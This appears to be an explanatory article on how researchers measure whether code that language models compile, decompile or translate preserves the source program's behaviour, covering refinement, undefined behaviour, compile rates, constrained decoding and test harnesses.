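# Measuring whether code generated by a language model preserves the behaviour of its source program

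## What does it mean for generated code to preserve its source program's behaviour?

Language models can compile C into the code that a compiler uses internally, turn machine code back into C, and rewrite routines to run faster. In each case, the new program is useful only if it still does what the old one did. Conventional compilers follow rules that engineers wrote to preserve a program's behaviour, but a language model predicts text, which doesn't guarantee that the behaviour stays the same, so researchers check the output. Their checks range from seeing whether a compiler accepts the code to proving mathematically that it behaves like the original.

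The *source program* is the program the model receives, and the *candidate* is the code the model produces. Researchers often also have a *reference output*, a trusted version of what the model should have produced, which usually comes from an ordinary compiler or a human programmer.

### A function that adds two integers

Here is a very small source program in C:

```c
int add(int a, int b) {
  return a + b;
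}
```

Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*, use this function to show how compilers represent code internally. Clang, the C compiler of the open-source LLVM project, turns it into the following when optimisation is off (minus alignment notes and a few other annotations):

```llvm
define i32 @add(i32 %a, i32 %b) {
entry:
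  %a.addr = alloca i32
  %b.addr = alloca i32
  store i32 %a, ptr %a.addr
  store i32 %b, ptr %b.addr
  %0 = load i32, ptr %a.addr
  %1 = load i32, ptr %b.addr
  %sum = add nsw i32 %0, %1
  ret i32 %sum
}
```

This is LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), the code the compiler uses internally between the source language and machine instructions. `i32` is the 32-bit integer type, and `ptr` is the type of a memory address. Names that start with `@` are global, and those that start with `%` are local to the function. Most of the local names are registers, which in LLVM IR receive a value exactly once. The label `entry:` starts a basic block, a run of instructions with no jumps in the middle that ends by returning or branching to another block. This function needs only one block, but a loop or an `if` would usually need several.

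Each `alloca` reserves a slot on the stack, memory that the function gives back when it returns. `store` writes a value to a slot and `load` reads it back. So the function copies both arguments into memory, reads them out again, adds them and returns the sum. The detour looks pointless, and for this function it is. LLVM's *Kaleidoscope* tutorial explains the habit: variables in a language like C can change and registers cannot, so Clang gives each variable a stack slot and leaves it to a later step, mem2reg, to remove the slots it can. After mem2reg the body is two instructions long:

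```llvm
  %sum = add nsw i32 %a, %b
  ret i32 %sum
```

Eight instructions have become two, and no caller could tell the difference.

The same question comes up wherever a model rewrites code. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 studies of language models in compilation. The tasks include compiling a programming language to assembly, decompiling (the reverse), translating between programming languages, translating binaries and optimising IR. IRIS-14B, a model from Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues, translates GIMPLE, the IR of the GCC compiler, into LLVM IR. GIMPLE is closer to C than LLVM IR is. For `add`, it puts `a + b` in a temporary variable and returns that.

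Zhang and colleagues hold that any workflow in which a model modifies code directly needs a validation step, because models, unlike traditional compilers, are neither deterministic nor fully reliable. Reliability matters more here than determinism, since a model with its randomness turned off still repeats its mistakes. Compilers have plenty of errors too, but engineers can inspect their rules and fix them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes peephole optimisers, which replace short instruction sequences with more efficient ones, as among the most error-prone parts of a compiler.

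### Observable behaviour and equivalence

The *As-if rule* lets C compilers transform a program in any way that preserves its observable behaviour. The C standard defines that behaviour in *5.1.2.3 Program execution* as accesses to volatile objects (variables that something outside the program may read or change), the data in files when the program ends, and the exchange of input and output with interactive devices.

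Return values are missing from that list because the standard defines behaviour for whole programs, and `add` is only part of one. An evaluator who tests single functions also has to check anything a caller could later print or save. In work on generated code, *observable behaviour* therefore usually covers return values, output, memory written, crashes and whether the program ends. A version of `add` that also prints the sum behaves differently from the original, even though it returns the same values.

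Two programs are *equivalent* if they have the same observable behaviour on every valid input. *Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formal version, observational equivalence, which requires two programs to return the same sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs. For example, multiplying by 8 is equivalent to shifting the bits three places to the left. Both turn 5 into 40, and in LLVM IR `mul i32 %x, 8` and `shl i32 %x, 3` give the same result for all 2³² values of `%x`.

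### Undefined behaviour and refinement

The word "valid" in that definition is difficult to interpret because C sets no required result for some operations. On an ordinary machine, the largest `int` in C is 2,147,483,647, so the sum in `add(2147483647, 1)` does not fit. This overflow is *undefined behaviour*, which means the compiler may assume it never happens, and the program may do anything if it does.

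LLVM IR expresses part of this freedom with the flag `nsw` ("no signed wrap"). If an `add nsw` overflows, it yields *poison*, a marker for an erroneous value. Most later calculations that use poison also yield poison, but it has no effect if nothing uses it. By contrast, LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour classes division by zero as immediate undefined behaviour, so the compiler does not have to preserve anything the program does on that run, including output it would have printed before the division.

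Equivalence is too strict a demand here, since a candidate should be free to give a sensible answer where the source program gives none. The usual requirement is *refinement*: the candidate matches the source wherever the source's behaviour is defined, and it adds no undefined behaviour. Take the two-instruction `add` as the source program and vary its first line:

| Instruction in the candidate | `add(2, 3)` | `add(2147483647, 1)` | Relation to the source |
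|---|---|---|---|
| `add nsw i32 %b, %a` | 5 | poison | equivalent |
| `add i32 %a, %b` | 5 | −2147483648 | refines it |
| `sub nsw i32 %a, %b` | −1 | 2147483646 | wrong |

Without `nsw`, the addition wraps round to the most negative integer. That is acceptable because the source's result is poison at that input. If the wrapping version is the source and the `nsw` version is the candidate, the candidate fails because it produces poison where the source produces a definite value. LLVM allows a compiler to replace poison with a concrete value, but not the reverse.

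A change that looks harmless can alter a program's behaviour. One function in LLVM's manual takes a condition and a number `v`, and returns 3 divided by `v` if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the function is rewritten to do the division first and pick the result afterwards, it divides by zero when the condition is false and `v` is 0, whereas the original returns 0.

Ralf Jung notes in *clarify assumption* (2020) that refinement is also transitive, so if B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A. A compiler can therefore apply many correct steps in sequence. If a model's candidate refines its source, the code a correct compiler produces from that candidate also refines the source, and nobody has to recheck the whole chain.

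Languages differ in which behaviour they leave undefined, which complicates translation between them. Signed overflow is undefined in C, but an x86 processor's ordinary add instruction wraps. A decompiler that turns that instruction into `a + b` on C `int`s therefore adds undefined behaviour that the machine code did not have. Tests would rarely catch this, because most compilers turn `a + b` back into a wrapping instruction. A faithful translation would use unsigned arithmetic, which C defines to wrap.

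### What the evaluator has to decide

These definitions leave open what to compare. The stack slots in the unoptimised `add` are gone once the function returns, so nobody compares them. But a function that sorts an array in place may return nothing and affect only the caller's memory, so a test that looked only at return values would pass a candidate that did nothing. Näumann and colleagues use test programs that compute a single checksum over intermediate values for the entire run, and they count a candidate as correct if its checksum matches. This method does not check anything left out of the checksum.

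A definition of preserved behaviour also has to cover crashes. Näumann and colleagues group crashes and timeouts as runtime errors, separate from candidates that finish with the wrong checksum, and count both groups as failures. Crashes are harder to judge when the source program itself fails on some input. Integer division by zero in Java throws an exception that the language defines, so a translation has to reproduce it. The same division is undefined in C, so a translation from C has no defined behaviour to preserve for that input. A model that translates Java to C must therefore add an explicit check for zero.

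Floating-point rounding can make a program's result depend on the order of its additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An evaluator who requires identical bits will reject generated code that only regroups this sum. The evaluator can allow a tolerance instead, but has to choose its size, and a loose tolerance can hide a real error.

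Comparisons of behaviour usually leave out running time. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, define correctness as preserving observable behaviour whenever the original program is free of undefined behaviour. They estimate speed separately, in processor cycles and micro-operations, and their term "behaviorally valid" covers both correctness and speed. Running time still affects testing, because every test needs a cut-off, and a candidate that reaches it may be slow or may be looping forever. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues built one of their test sets from programming-contest entries that finished each test within 15 seconds.

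### Why no checker can settle every case

Suppose an evaluator has made all these choices. The ideal tool would take any source program and any candidate and always report correctly whether the two are equivalent. No such tool can exist. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and a perfect equivalence checker would solve it. Pick any program H and any input i, and write this candidate for `add`:

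```c
int add(int a, int b) {
  run_H_on_i();      /* ignore whatever it produces */
  return a + b;
}
```

The candidate is equivalent to the original `add` exactly when H stops on i, because otherwise the candidate runs forever too. We could therefore use a checker that always judged equivalence correctly to determine whether any H stops on any i, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that.

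Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs behave like a given source program and others don't, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does.

Both theorems assume unlimited memory, so they don't strictly apply to real machines, but testing every input is still impractical even for a function as simple as `add`. It takes two 32-bit integers, which makes 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

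The theorems rule out a method that works for every pair of programs, but proofs are still possible for particular pairs. For example, we can prove that `a + b` equals `b + a` without running 2⁶⁴ tests. Alive2, a tool that checks refinement between pieces of LLVM IR, automates such reasoning but sometimes fails to reach a result. Showing that a candidate is wrong can be much easier, because it takes only one input where the source program has a defined result and the candidate finishes with a different one. Every practical measure covers only some of the inputs, covers only some of the programs, or measures something other than behaviour.

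A proof also needs an exact account of what programs in both languages mean. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues point out that GIMPLE has no formal specification and that LLVM IR's documentation is not a complete formal semantics. They conclude that they cannot prove their translations correct, so they compile and run them instead. Unlike Turing's obstacle, this one could in principle be removed by writing the missing definitions.

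### The source program as answer key

Running generated code is informative only if the evaluator knows what it should produce. Software testers call the source of expected results an *oracle*. When a model writes code from a written description, someone has to work out the expected result of each test, and the description may not contain enough detail to do so. For example, "Add two numbers" doesn't specify what to do on overflow.

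Translation mostly removes the need to write expected answers by hand, because running the source program produces them. If the source program returns 5 for the inputs 2 and 3, the generated program should return 5 too. This also works for inputs that nobody thought of beforehand. Näumann and colleagues generated 1,024 random C programs, compiled them and recorded their checksums. They then had a model decompile the binaries and compared the checksums of the results with the originals.

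The source program's output can't always be used to judge the generated code. If an input triggers undefined behaviour in the source program, the resulting output is not a valid standard, so such inputs must be excluded. Programs that read the clock or draw random numbers give different output on each run. The source program also has to run, which for a function cut out of a large project means recovering the types and helper functions it relies on. ExeBench, a collection of C functions from real repositories, supplies each function with a wrapper that makes it executable. Even so, Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues kept 1,764 of the 2,134 ExeBench functions they started with, those whose trusted LLVM IR worked in their test set-up.

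The source program defines the correct behaviour, including any bugs. A candidate that fixes an off-by-one error has therefore failed to preserve behaviour, even if the user would welcome the fix.

### Three families of measure

Syntax measures record whether the candidate parses and whether the target toolchain accepts it. Behaviour measures compare what the source program and the candidate do, either by proof or by running them. I/O accuracy, for example, runs the candidates and reports the share that give the expected output on every test input. Similarity measures compare the candidate's text or structure with a reference output. The best known is BLEU, which scores shared word sequences.

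Even for a function as simple as `add`, code can compile or resemble a correct version without behaving correctly. A candidate that always returns 0 compiles but is wrong for almost every input. Changing `add` to `sub` in the long version of the IR leaves nearly all of the text intact but makes the function wrong, while the two-instruction version is correct but shares little text with the long one. Trained models also produce code that compiles but is wrong. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues had LLM Compiler, a Meta model trained on LLVM IR and assembly, translate the GIMPLE of programming-contest entries. Of its translations, 80.93% compiled and 0.45% passed the tests.

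## What does it show when the generated code parses and compiles?

The compile rate is the share of candidates that the target toolchain accepts. A toolchain consists of several programs, and papers differ on how many of them must accept a candidate for it to count as compiling. LLVM IR has five separate checks.

### The five checks

| Check | Tool | Requirement | A version of `add` that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
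| Parsing | LLVM's parser | The text follows the grammar, and names and types match up | `%sum = add nsw i32 %a %b` (no comma) |
| Verification | LLVM's verifier | The instructions form a well-formed function | `%sum = add nsw i32 %a, %sum` |
| Object file | `llc` | The target processor has a way to do each operation | One that calls an x86-only operation when the target is ARM |
| Linking | The linker, usually run through `clang` | Every function that the program calls has one definition | One named `@sum`, when the test program calls `add` |
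| Starting | The operating system | The libraries that the program loads are on the machine | One that needs a missing library |

The second row resembles an example in LLVM's language manual, `%x = add i32 1, %x`. The parser accepts this line, but the code is not well formed because the instruction needs its own result as an input. Because the verifier runs automatically after parsing, papers usually report parsing and verification failures together as "syntax".

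According to a comment at the top of its source file, *Verifier.cpp*, LLVM's verifier tries to ensure that code is well formed but does not offer the fuller guarantees of Java's verifier. One of the rules listed there is that both operands of an operation must have the same type. When the IR arrives as text, the parser catches most type mismatches before the verifier runs, because an instruction such as `add i32 %a, %b` states the type once and the parser checks both operands against it.

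A C linker matches names and ignores types, so a candidate that defines `@add` for 64-bit integers will still link with a test program that passes it 32-bit integers.

A reported compilation rate can also include whether the program ran correctly. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025), Zhang, Gao and colleagues had four models from 2024 translate 20 C routines into assembly. Their "compilation success rate" is the share of outputs that ran and gave the right result, which is usually called a test pass rate. They counted 16,159 errors that occurred before the program could run, of which 7,269 were faulty instructions and only 267 were undefined references, the typical linking failure. Programs that ran produced 1,156 segmentation faults (forbidden memory accesses), 438 illegal instructions and 622 wrong results.

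### Type errors and wrong constants

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test on LLVM IR in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose which of LLVM's optimisation steps would shrink a function most. As an extra exercise, the model also wrote out the optimised code. On 100,000 functions unseen in training, 90.3% of this code compiled.

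Only 280 of the 9,744 failures were plain syntax errors. Type errors accounted for 5,777, and another 1,113 came from values that the code used but never defined. The model made few grammatical mistakes, and most failures came from one line being inconsistent with another. In one case it defined `%15` as an integer and later used it as a true-or-false value. In another it dropped one character while copying a 493-character string, which caused a type error because an LLVM string's type includes its length.

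The same model produced code that compiled and was wrong. One source function, shortened here and in current notation, was this:

```llvm
define i8 @f1() {
  %1 = alloca i64
  store i64 3718042838174166437, ptr %1
  %2 = load i64, ptr %1
  %3 = trunc i64 %2 to i8
  ret i8 %3
}
```

`trunc` keeps the lowest 8 bits of the number, which equal −91 as a signed integer. A compiler can compute this in advance and reduce the body to `ret i8 -91`. The model also reduced the function to a constant, but to the wrong one. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, all legal here, so 255 wrong answers would pass every check in the table.

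In a further experiment, Cummins and colleagues trained a model to apply one optimisation at a time. One source function computed 0 − (0 − x), which equals x, and stored the result. The model correctly removed the two subtractions but stored 0 instead of x, and its code also compiled.

Of the 100,000 outputs, 90.3% compiled, and 68.4% matched the compiler's own output character for character. The remaining 21.9% compiled but differed from the compiler's output. Some of these were surely correct, since renaming a register changes the text but not the behaviour. The number is unknown because many of the functions came without test inputs, so the researchers could not run them to check. If we trust the compiler, between 68.4% and 90.3% of all outputs were correct.

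Judging this middle group by eye is difficult. Cummins and colleagues give an example of an unsafe optimisation that looks acceptable under the definition of refinement. The model deleted a loop that counts `i` upwards until `i * i` exceeds a number `y`. They object that the loop never ends when `y` is the largest `int`, so removing it changes the behaviour. But the compiler's version marks the multiplication `nsw`, which makes the product poison when it overflows at `i` = 46,341. The loop then branches on poison, which is undefined behaviour.

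In *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's LLM Compiler to reproduce the effect of random sequences of optimisation steps on 500 pieces of code. The best version's output compiled 95.6% of the time and exactly matched the compiler's output 20% of the time. Assuming the compiler's output was correct, the share of the model's outputs that preserved behaviour could be anywhere from 20% to 95.6%.

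### The IRIS-14B study

Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues ran the candidate translations from IRIS-14B, their model for translating GIMPLE to LLVM IR. They built it by further training Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, on about 320,000 pairs of GIMPLE and LLVM IR, each pair compiled from the same C code.

Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues used two test sets. ExeBench-IRIS has 1,764 functions from real repositories, averaging 20 lines of C. CodeForces-IRIS has 1,192 complete programs submitted to programming contests, averaging 57 lines. To avoid testing near-duplicates, the researchers sorted the entries for each contest problem into three clusters by structure and running behaviour, and kept the most typical entry from each.

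The wrappers that ExeBench supplies are in C++, so the researchers built each ExeBench test in three steps:

1. `llc` turns the model's text into an object file.
2. A tool called `ctags` lists the C declarations that the wrapper needs, and these go into the wrapper in an `extern "C"` block, which makes the C++ compiler look for plain C names.
3. `clang++` links the wrapper with the object file.

The finished program then runs on stored inputs, and it passes if its outputs match the stored outputs. The table shows percentages averaged over three attempts at each item. "Share" is the number that passed divided by the number that compiled.

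| Model | CodeForces: compiled | Passed | Share | ExeBench: compiled | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.83 | 10.33 | 74.7 | 68.86 | 48.49 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13.17 | 10.07 | 76.5 | 71.57 | 49.91 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.43 | 19.30 | 82.4 | 80.54 | 72.84 | 90.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.44 | 8.22 | 71.9 | 74.00 | 61.32 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.06 | 0.02 | too few | 42.39 | 31.76 | 74.9 |
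| LLM Compiler | 80.93 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 61.80 | 23.23 | 37.6 |
| IRIS-14B | 73.24 | 63.26 | 86.4 | 86.89 | 79.06 | 91.0 |

On the contest programs, LLM Compiler ranks first of seven by compile rate but sixth by tests passed. In an average run, about 965 of its 1,192 translations compiled and about 5 passed the tests. IRIS-14B's translations compiled less often, but 86.4% of those that compiled also passed.

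LLM Compiler's intended tasks did not involve GIMPLE, so the result does not show how well it performs them. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues suggest that its training on LLVM IR lets it write valid code without necessarily preserving the source program's meaning. Conventional tools can have the same problem. Näumann and colleagues found that 82% to 96% of the output of RetDec, a conventional decompiler, compiled, but none of it was correct.

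For the other models, compiling was the main obstacle. On ExeBench, gpt-oss-120b and IRIS-14B have almost the same share, 90.4% and 91.0%, so IRIS-14B's lead comes almost entirely from producing more code that compiles. The shares need some caution because short, simple programs are more likely to compile, so a model that compiles only 23% of the items has probably had its share calculated on easier ones.

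### A program that always compiles

The version of `add` that always returns 0 passes all five checks because none of them uses the source program. The parser, the verifier and `llc` take only the candidate as input, and the linker also checks that the names used by the test program are defined. A complete program doesn't have to match any names in a test program, so a model could ignore its input, output `int main(void) { return 0; }` every time and reach a compile rate of 100%. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues make the same point about LLM Compiler's high score.

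Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle trained a small model to compile C to assembly, and 98.5% of its output was valid, but none of the functions were correct. A compile rate measures how well a model has learned to write the target language, which it can do without learning to translate.

### Forcing the output to be valid

*Constrained decoding* can raise the compile rate by using a parser to stop the model from writing invalid code. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. Constrained decoding checks each drawn token and keeps it if the text so far plus that token could still be extended into a valid program. Otherwise, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model draws again.

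In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) define the acceptable beginnings of a program in a language *L* as the strings *s* for which some ending *s′* makes *ss′* a program in *L*. Earlier systems took *L* to be everything the grammar allows. Mündler and colleagues also enforced the type rules of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Suppose the code so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` expects a string. The grammar allows `, 10)` next, which the model CodeLlama 34B wrote when unconstrained. The type rules exclude it and allow `.toString()`.

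Types matter more than grammar here, as they did in the LLVM IR of Cummins and colleagues. On average, 94% of the compile errors in the models' TypeScript were type errors. When six models translated Python to TypeScript, type constraints removed more than half of the compile errors, but the test pass rate rose by only 5% in relative terms. For Gemma 2 27B on one benchmark, compile errors fell from 20 to 3 while the pass rate rose from 86.6% to 87.7%.

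The gain was small partly because few translations had failed to compile without the constraints. When the stronger models wrote code from descriptions, about two thirds of the programs that compiled only because of the constraints also passed their tests. The method therefore helps with code that was nearly right, but it cannot prevent a program from subtracting where it should add, because `a - b` has the same type as `a + b`.

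In a later study, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same six models with and without these constraints and found that the constraints did harm. At the lowest randomness setting, they raised CodeLlama 34B's compile rate from 92.6% to 94.9% but lowered its test pass rate from 50.3% to 46.5%. Both rates fell for Qwen-2.5-32B, with its test pass rate dropping from 82.3% to 72.3%.

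The cause was that the checker rejected some valid code. It supports only part of TypeScript and does not let a function call another defined later in the file. In one task, a model began writing a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined afterwards. The checker blocked the name after `is`, so the model continued with `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without it.

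The two studies disagree mainly because they applied the constraints differently. Mündler and colleagues knew that their checker was incomplete, so they kept every program that already compiled and used the constraints only to regenerate those that didn't. This method estimates what a complete checker would achieve and cannot break a program that already works. Biagiola and colleagues applied the existing checker to every program.

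A complete grammar for the configuration format TOML raised Gemma-2-2B's valid output from 58.9% to 87.2% and its exact matches with the reference from 31.3% to 48.1%. An 80-billion-parameter model, which rarely made syntax mistakes, did not improve. Changing one grammar rule to forbid the space before an equals sign cut the larger model's exact matches from 62.5% to 1.9%, even though the space has no meaning in TOML.

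Other recent results are also mixed. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) applies grammar constraints to diffusion models, which can fill in text out of order, and reports that the share of correct C++ programs rose from 25.6% to 33.5% for one model. Other constraint methods in the same comparison sometimes made results worse. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) applies the technique to MLIR, the LLVM project's framework for compiler IRs, and cites work by Schall and de Melo in which several small models passed fewer tests under constraints.

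Stronger rules do not ensure that the generated code preserves the source program's behaviour either. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method that guarantees that scripts finish and run without errors, but the version of `add` that returns 0 also meets that standard.

A constraint that tried to enforce the right behaviour directly could reject almost nothing while the model is still writing. If a candidate for `add` begins by subtracting `b` from `a`, the next lines can still ignore that result and compute the sum, so the constraint has to accept the beginning. It would have to judge the finished program instead, which requires an equivalence checker, and no such checker can work for every case.

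### Sound code that fails to compile

A correct translation can also be recorded as a failure, often because of the test set-up. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 150 failed translations. Some of the C programs had failed only because the evaluation script used a bare command such as `gcc file.c -o file`. A program that calls mathematical functions may also need the flag `-lm`, which links the mathematics library. Without it, the linker reports an undefined reference and the script records a bad translation.

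Models often surround their code with explanations, which would cause compile errors if left in. The test system in *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) scores each line of the answer as code or prose and keeps the code. It also renames the main class in Java programs, because Java requires a public class to have the same name as its file.

Missing declarations cause similar problems because a C++ wrapper cannot call an undeclared function. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues needed the `ctags` step for this reason. Even a perfect translator would have scored at most 82.7% if they had kept the ExeBench functions whose trusted LLVM IR failed in this set-up.

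Some rejected candidates contain a real mistake that is trivial to fix. C++ allows two functions to share a name if their parameters differ, and its compilers distinguish them by adding the parameter types to their names in the IR. IRIS-14B was trained on C, which doesn't allow functions to share a name in this way. Given a C++ class with two functions called `f`, it wrote two functions with the right parameters but called both `@A::f`. The duplicate name makes the module invalid, and giving each function its own name fixes it.

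Whether code compiles also depends on the compiler's version. LLVM 21 stopped accepting multiplication inside constant expressions, so a file that uses it is valid in LLVM 20 but not in LLVM 21, even though the code's meaning hasn't changed. Such breaks seem to be uncommon. An early version of IRIS-14B was trained on LLVM 14 output, and LLVM 22 could still compile its code. But compile rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same compiler version, so a paper should state which one it used.

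### Uses of the compile rate

If the set-up is fair, the compile rate is an upper limit on correctness, because code that doesn't compile can't be run. Calculating it requires no test inputs or reference output, so an evaluator can do it for any collection of source programs. The compile rate also helps identify what a model is doing wrong. If 23% of a model's translations compile and most of those are correct, the model needs to learn the target language, whereas LLM Compiler's figures on the contest programs point to a failure to translate.

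Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues used compile failures to find out which features of C caused problems for IRIS-14B. Programs with structs (records that group several variables) failed to compile almost 35 percentage points more often than programs without them. The model has to work out each field's position in memory, which GIMPLE leaves implicit but LLVM IR has to calculate. Calls to memory functions such as `malloc` and writes to arrays each raised the failure rate by 25 to 30 points. This analysis covers only compile failures, so it cannot show which features lead to wrong answers.

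A model can also use compile errors to repair its code, because they usually identify the line and the fault. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes such repair loops as similar to constrained decoding but less efficient. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a system that returns error messages to a model that optimises IR and asks it to try again. Of 19 programs that failed at first, 17 had only syntax errors and two had both syntax and semantic errors. The model corrected all 19 within nine rounds, and each check took 2.46 milliseconds on average.

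## How is behavioural agreement measured by running tests?

Researchers test whether a candidate behaves like its source program by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. A *test harness* is the code that supplies the inputs, calls the function and checks the result. Small changes to a harness can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### The procedure on one function

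Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, give an example of a decompiler's mistake that is easy to miss. The original function splits a number into two factors that are as close together as possible. Shortened and renamed, it is:

```c
void factor(int *out, int n) {
  int x = 1;
  while (x != n && !(x >= n / x && n % x == 0))
    x++;
  out[0] = x;
  out[1] = n / x;
}
```

LLM4Decompile, an open model trained to turn machine code into C, left out the condition `n % x == 0`. Its version stops at the first `x` that is large enough, even if `x` does not divide `n`. A harness can find the error in six steps:

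1. Choose the inputs, here the whole numbers from 1 to 10.
2. Run the source program on each input. A decompiler's source program is machine code, which runs as it is. A C program first goes through a trusted compiler.
3. Record the results. `factor` returns nothing, so the harness has to read the two numbers it writes to `out`.
4. Compile the candidate and link it with the same harness.
5. Run it on the same inputs, with a time limit.
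6. Compare the two sets of results.

| `n` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 3, 2 | 7, 1 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Candidate | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The candidate agrees with the source on five of the ten inputs, so it scores zero under the usual all-or-nothing rule. For example, *LEGO-Compiler* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) runs each function on ten inputs and counts it as correct only if all ten results match.

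All-or-nothing scoring counts a function as correct only if its output matches the source program's on every test input. This follows from the definition of equivalence, which covers every valid input. The share of inputs with matching outputs can be misleading as a score. A model that gets 90% of inputs right on every function produces no correct functions, yet it scores the same as a model that gets 90% of functions entirely right and the rest entirely wrong. The share is still useful for finding out what went wrong.

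All-or-nothing scores depend on the number of inputs tested. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten random tests but only a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred. Pass rates from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

### Three names for similar measures

Researchers who study translation between programming languages call this measure *computational accuracy*. Szafraniec, Rozière and colleagues (*Code Translation with Compiler Representations*, 2022) count a translation as correct if it passes a series of unit tests. They credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and to TransCoder, a 2020 translation model whose test set has 852 programming-contest solutions in C++, Java and Python.

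In work on compilation, behavioural agreement measured by running tests is usually called I/O accuracy or I/O pass rate. Work on decompilation uses the term *re-executability*, because the recovered code has to be compiled and run again. *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers* (2026) credits LLM4Decompile with popularising this kind of evaluation.

The definitions vary more between studies than between names. For example, studies take their expected results from different sources. HumanEval-Decompile, a set of 164 small C functions, uses assertions that people wrote for the original Python problems. ExeBench stores the outputs of an earlier run. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares the candidate with assembly that Clang produces from the same program with optimisation off.

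Studies also calculate pass rates over different totals. In one experiment in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) had LLM4Decompile write 100 candidates for each of 1,000 ExeBench functions. They excluded the 572 functions for which no candidate compiled. At least one candidate passed for 75.7% of the remaining 428. If the excluded functions count as failures, the figure is about 32%.

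### How ExeBench makes functions runnable

In *ExeBench*, Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues built a toolchain that collects C functions from GitHub and supplies the types and helper functions they need to run. They report 4.5 million functions that compile and 700,000 that run.

*ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) describes how the toolchain fills in a function's missing definitions. The toolchain first searches the function's own repository, then a larger collection of GitHub code. If several repositories have the same definition, it takes the one from the repository with the most stars. If none has it, a tool called Psyche-C infers a definition that lets the function compile. One of ExeBench's test sets has 2,134 functions with real definitions, and another has 5,000 with synthetic ones.

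A generator then reads the types of the function's parameters, produces input values from a random seed, runs the function and stores the outputs. The collection can be so large because no one has to write the tests.

Automation also produced some poor test cases. Ashok and colleagues found that 27.4% of the functions in the real test set have trivial bodies, mostly of two lines or fewer, and these raise average scores. About 9% of functions in the whole collection use a placeholder type, such as a `struct rectangle` whose only field is an integer called `dummy`. A test of such a function is weak evidence about the original program. Fang and colleagues rewrote many ExeBench programs to meet the C and C++ standards, then kept the 200 with the longest LLVM IR so that their test set would not be too easy.

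### How the set-up changes the score

Missing declarations have the largest effect in these studies. Ghidra, a conventional decompiler, often produces C that refers to functions, types and global variables without declaring them. Shypula and colleagues wrote an exporter that adds the declarations from Ghidra's internal databases. On unoptimised ExeBench functions with their names removed, the exporter raised the share that compiled from 35.2% to 95.2% and the share that passed the tests from 29.4% to 83.1%.

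The exporter also changed the ranking. Without it, Ghidra passed the tests for slightly fewer of these functions than LLM4Decompile, which passed for 30.2%. With it, Ghidra passed more often than any language model did on one attempt, including the researchers' own model, which reached 68.1%. Without the declarations, the comparison would mainly have reflected that Ghidra's output was incomplete as a C file.

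The harness also has to call the candidate with the right arguments, and machine code doesn't always show what they are. Consider these two declarations:

```c
float scale(int a, float b);
float scale(float b, int a);
```

On 64-bit Intel processors, integers and floating-point numbers arrive in separate sets of registers. Both versions of `scale` therefore read `a` and `b` from the same registers and compile to the same machine code. A decompiler given only this function has to guess the parameter order, and if it guesses wrong, a correct translation fails the tests. In the real test set, 11.5% of functions mix the two kinds of parameter. Constants cause a similar problem, because compilers often store them outside the function's code, and ExeBench's assembly then gives only their address.

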